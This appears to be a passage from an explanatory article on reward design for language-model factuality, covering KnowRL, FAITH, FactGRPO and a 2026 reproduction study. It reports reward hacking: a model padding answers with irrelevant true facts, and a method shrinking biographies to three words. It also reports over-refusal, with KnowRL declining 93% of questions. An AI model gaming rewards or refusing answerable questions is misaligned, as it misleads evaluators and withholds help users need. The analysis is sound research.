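With this method, the average answer from Google's Gemma 2B grew from 66.8 claims to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, so the number of unsupported claims per answer rose from about 15 to about 28. Llama 3 8B's precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5% with only slightly more claims, so its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer. A higher F1 score can therefore result from fewer errors or just from a longer answer.

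### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Ren and colleagues give a model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their method, KnowRL, also rewards correct formatting and the share of supported facts in the model's reasoning. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This exceeds the 1 point for declining only when p is above 2/3.

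After training, one of the small reasoning models gave wrong answers to 57.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions, down from 78.0%, and declined to answer 40.7%, up from 20.3%. These figures leave five correct answers both before and after, so the whole improvement came from declining more often. That is still useful to someone who would otherwise have believed a wrong answer.

Rewarding a model for declining can also make it decline too often. *KnowRL* uses reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers and two refusals when asked about a debut. Under KnowRL's scoring, the average reward is −0.5, so the refusals are above average and become more likely. They would still be above average if declining earned −0.5 points, because the average would then be about −0.9. *KARL* (2026) found that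 groups containing only wrong answers and refusals dominate early training on hard questions, and that fixed rewards can push a model into declining every question before it has learned which ones it can answer. It therefore trains the model to answer in an early stage and to decline in a later one.

The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

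*FAITH* gives the model an estimate of its own knowledge. Dong and colleagues sample six answers to each training question. They class the model as knowing the fact if at least one answer is correct, and as "honest" if all six have the same meaning. They then write the resulting description into the prompt and add a reward or penalty that depends on it. A model that gives the same wrong debut year six times is classed as honest but lacking the knowledge.

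### How padding can raise a reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses a reward that combines precision, detail and relevance:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

S is again the number of supported claims, and T is the number of all claims. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

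The researchers added the relevance term after an early model exploited the other two. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, the model identified him as an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The final version, which sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, can still reward padding. Suppose a biography of an actor makes ten claims, eight of them supported, and the judge prefers it. It scores 8/11 + 0.1, or about 0.83. If the model keeps the two unsupported claims and adds 20 true statements about Broadway in general, the score rises to 28/31, or about 0.90, even if the judge no longer prefers the biography.

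In the published experiments, the relevance term helped. Training without it raised average precision on six benchmarks from 45.0% to 69.7%, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the term lowered precision slightly, to 68.1%, and raised the preference rate to 54.4%. On biographies, training raised precision from 25.9% to 47.1% and also increased the number of supported claims.

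### The October 2026 reproduction

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* is the first independent attempt to reproduce all five methods. It calls the one with the three-part reward FactGRPO. The researchers first followed each paper's own set-up as closely as they could, but they did not fully reproduce any of the published results.

- FLAME improved biographies by 2.6 points over standard training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. But the judge preferred its answers to general instructions only 37.7% of the time, not 51.2%.

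- FactAlign's published model beat its base model by 2.7 points on F1@100. A newly trained version did 2.6 points worse than its base, probably because the researchers had left out the general preference data that the original training included.

- KnowRL's published model raised its accuracy on attempted questions from 2.0% to 5.7%. It did so by declining 93% of 500 questions, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

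- FactGRPO raised precision on biographies by 1.1 points, against 21.2 in the original paper, after about a tenth of the original training steps.

- FAITH gained an average of 0.33 points without its search stage. The original paper reported 1.20 points without search and about 10 with it, so most of its published gain depended on search.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the results on the same questions. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 490 biographies.

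| Method | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: declined | Biographies: precision | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

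No method significantly beat the original model overall. FactGRPO got slightly more SimpleQA questions right, but it answered many more questions and its share of wrong answers more than tripled. FAITH, whose training examples had short answers, had the highest precision on biographies because their average length fell from 274 words to three. The only significant gains appeared after the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, when FAITH's precision was higher than the original model's and FactGRPO's F1 score on biographies was 0.017 higher.

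About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies also contained padding, meaning supported claims that did not address the request, which its reward permits. The other methods with full-length answers padded at least as often, so the reward failed to discourage padding but did not clearly increase it.

The comparison is stronger evidence about these recipes on a small model than about factuality training in general. The researchers trained each method once, mostly for less time than the original papers did, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. FactGRPO had 400 training steps instead of about 3,700, and FAITH's reinforcement learning covered about a fifth of one pass through its data. Some original data and reward models were also unavailable. The automatic checkers add uncertainty too, as the audit of their labels found. The comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

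The results do not show how these methods would affect a frontier model with a full training budget. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to hallucinate less when answering from memory, and gpt-5-thinking did make far fewer errors than o3. But OpenAI does not describe the training in enough detail to tell whether it resembled any of the five methods.

In another 2026 study, Fan and colleagues tested CorVer, a method that rewards each sentence according to how often its subject and object appear together in Wikipedia, and also rewards a correct final answer. It raised accuracy for all six small models on all five question sets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the reproduction study, accuracy on PopQA rose from 32.0% to 36.7%. In the same comparison, KnowRL lowered it to 29.2%.

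The two studies measured different things. Fan and colleagues penalize a refusal as much as a wrong answer, so their training encourages the model to guess, and part of the gain in accuracy could come from fewer refusals. Their reward could also discourage true statements about little-known people. It subtracts 0.2 points for a true statement about a minor actor's debut if the actor and the production never appear together in Wikipedia, but adds 0.1 for a sentence about a famous pairing that appears at least 20 times.

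### What abstention costs

A model that declines more often gives fewer wrong answers, but it also withholds some right ones. Suppose one model answers 100 questions about debuts and gets 70 right. Another answers only the 50 of those it is most confident about and gets 45 right. Each correct answer earns one point, and declining earns none.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 0.5 points | Score if an error costs 3 points |
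|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 55 | −20 |
| Answers half | 45 | 5 | 50 | 42.5 | 30 |

The cautious model gives 25 fewer correct answers and 25 fewer wrong ones, so the two models score the same if each wrong answer loses one point. The model that answers everything is more useful for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does little harm, but the cautious one is better for a printed theatre programme. Because the better model depends on how much harm an error does, an open rubric states the penalty in the question.

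On very hard questions, a model can decline much more often and lose few correct answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave two fewer correct answers per 100 questions than o4-mini, which rarely declined, but 49 fewer wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher when each error loses more than about 0.04 points. If each error loses three points, declining every question would score higher than either model. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of declining.

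Declining to answer whenever confidence is low mostly removes answers about obscure people. A model that does this will still describe Meryl Streep's career but will often give no answer about a minor actor. It can preserve more information by leaving out only the doubtful details. For example, a biography can name the production in which an actor made her debut but omit the year if it is uncertain.

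Models still answer many questions they should decline. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions with missing information, false premises or no available answer, gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, and o3 declined 44%.

A model that is unsure of a debut can search for it before declining to answer, which takes extra time. But the search may find nothing, and an agent rewarded only for correct answers has no incentive to say so. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore trains search agents with a reward of 1 − p\* for declining, where p\* is an adjusted estimate of the agent's chance of answering correctly. The reward is then adjusted further to discourage agents from settling into a single behaviour. Before that adjustment, the expected reward for answering is p\*, so answering is better when p\* is above one half. If an agent has only a 20% chance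 of being right about a debut after searching, its expected reward is 0.2 for naming a production and 0.8 for saying that it could not find one.
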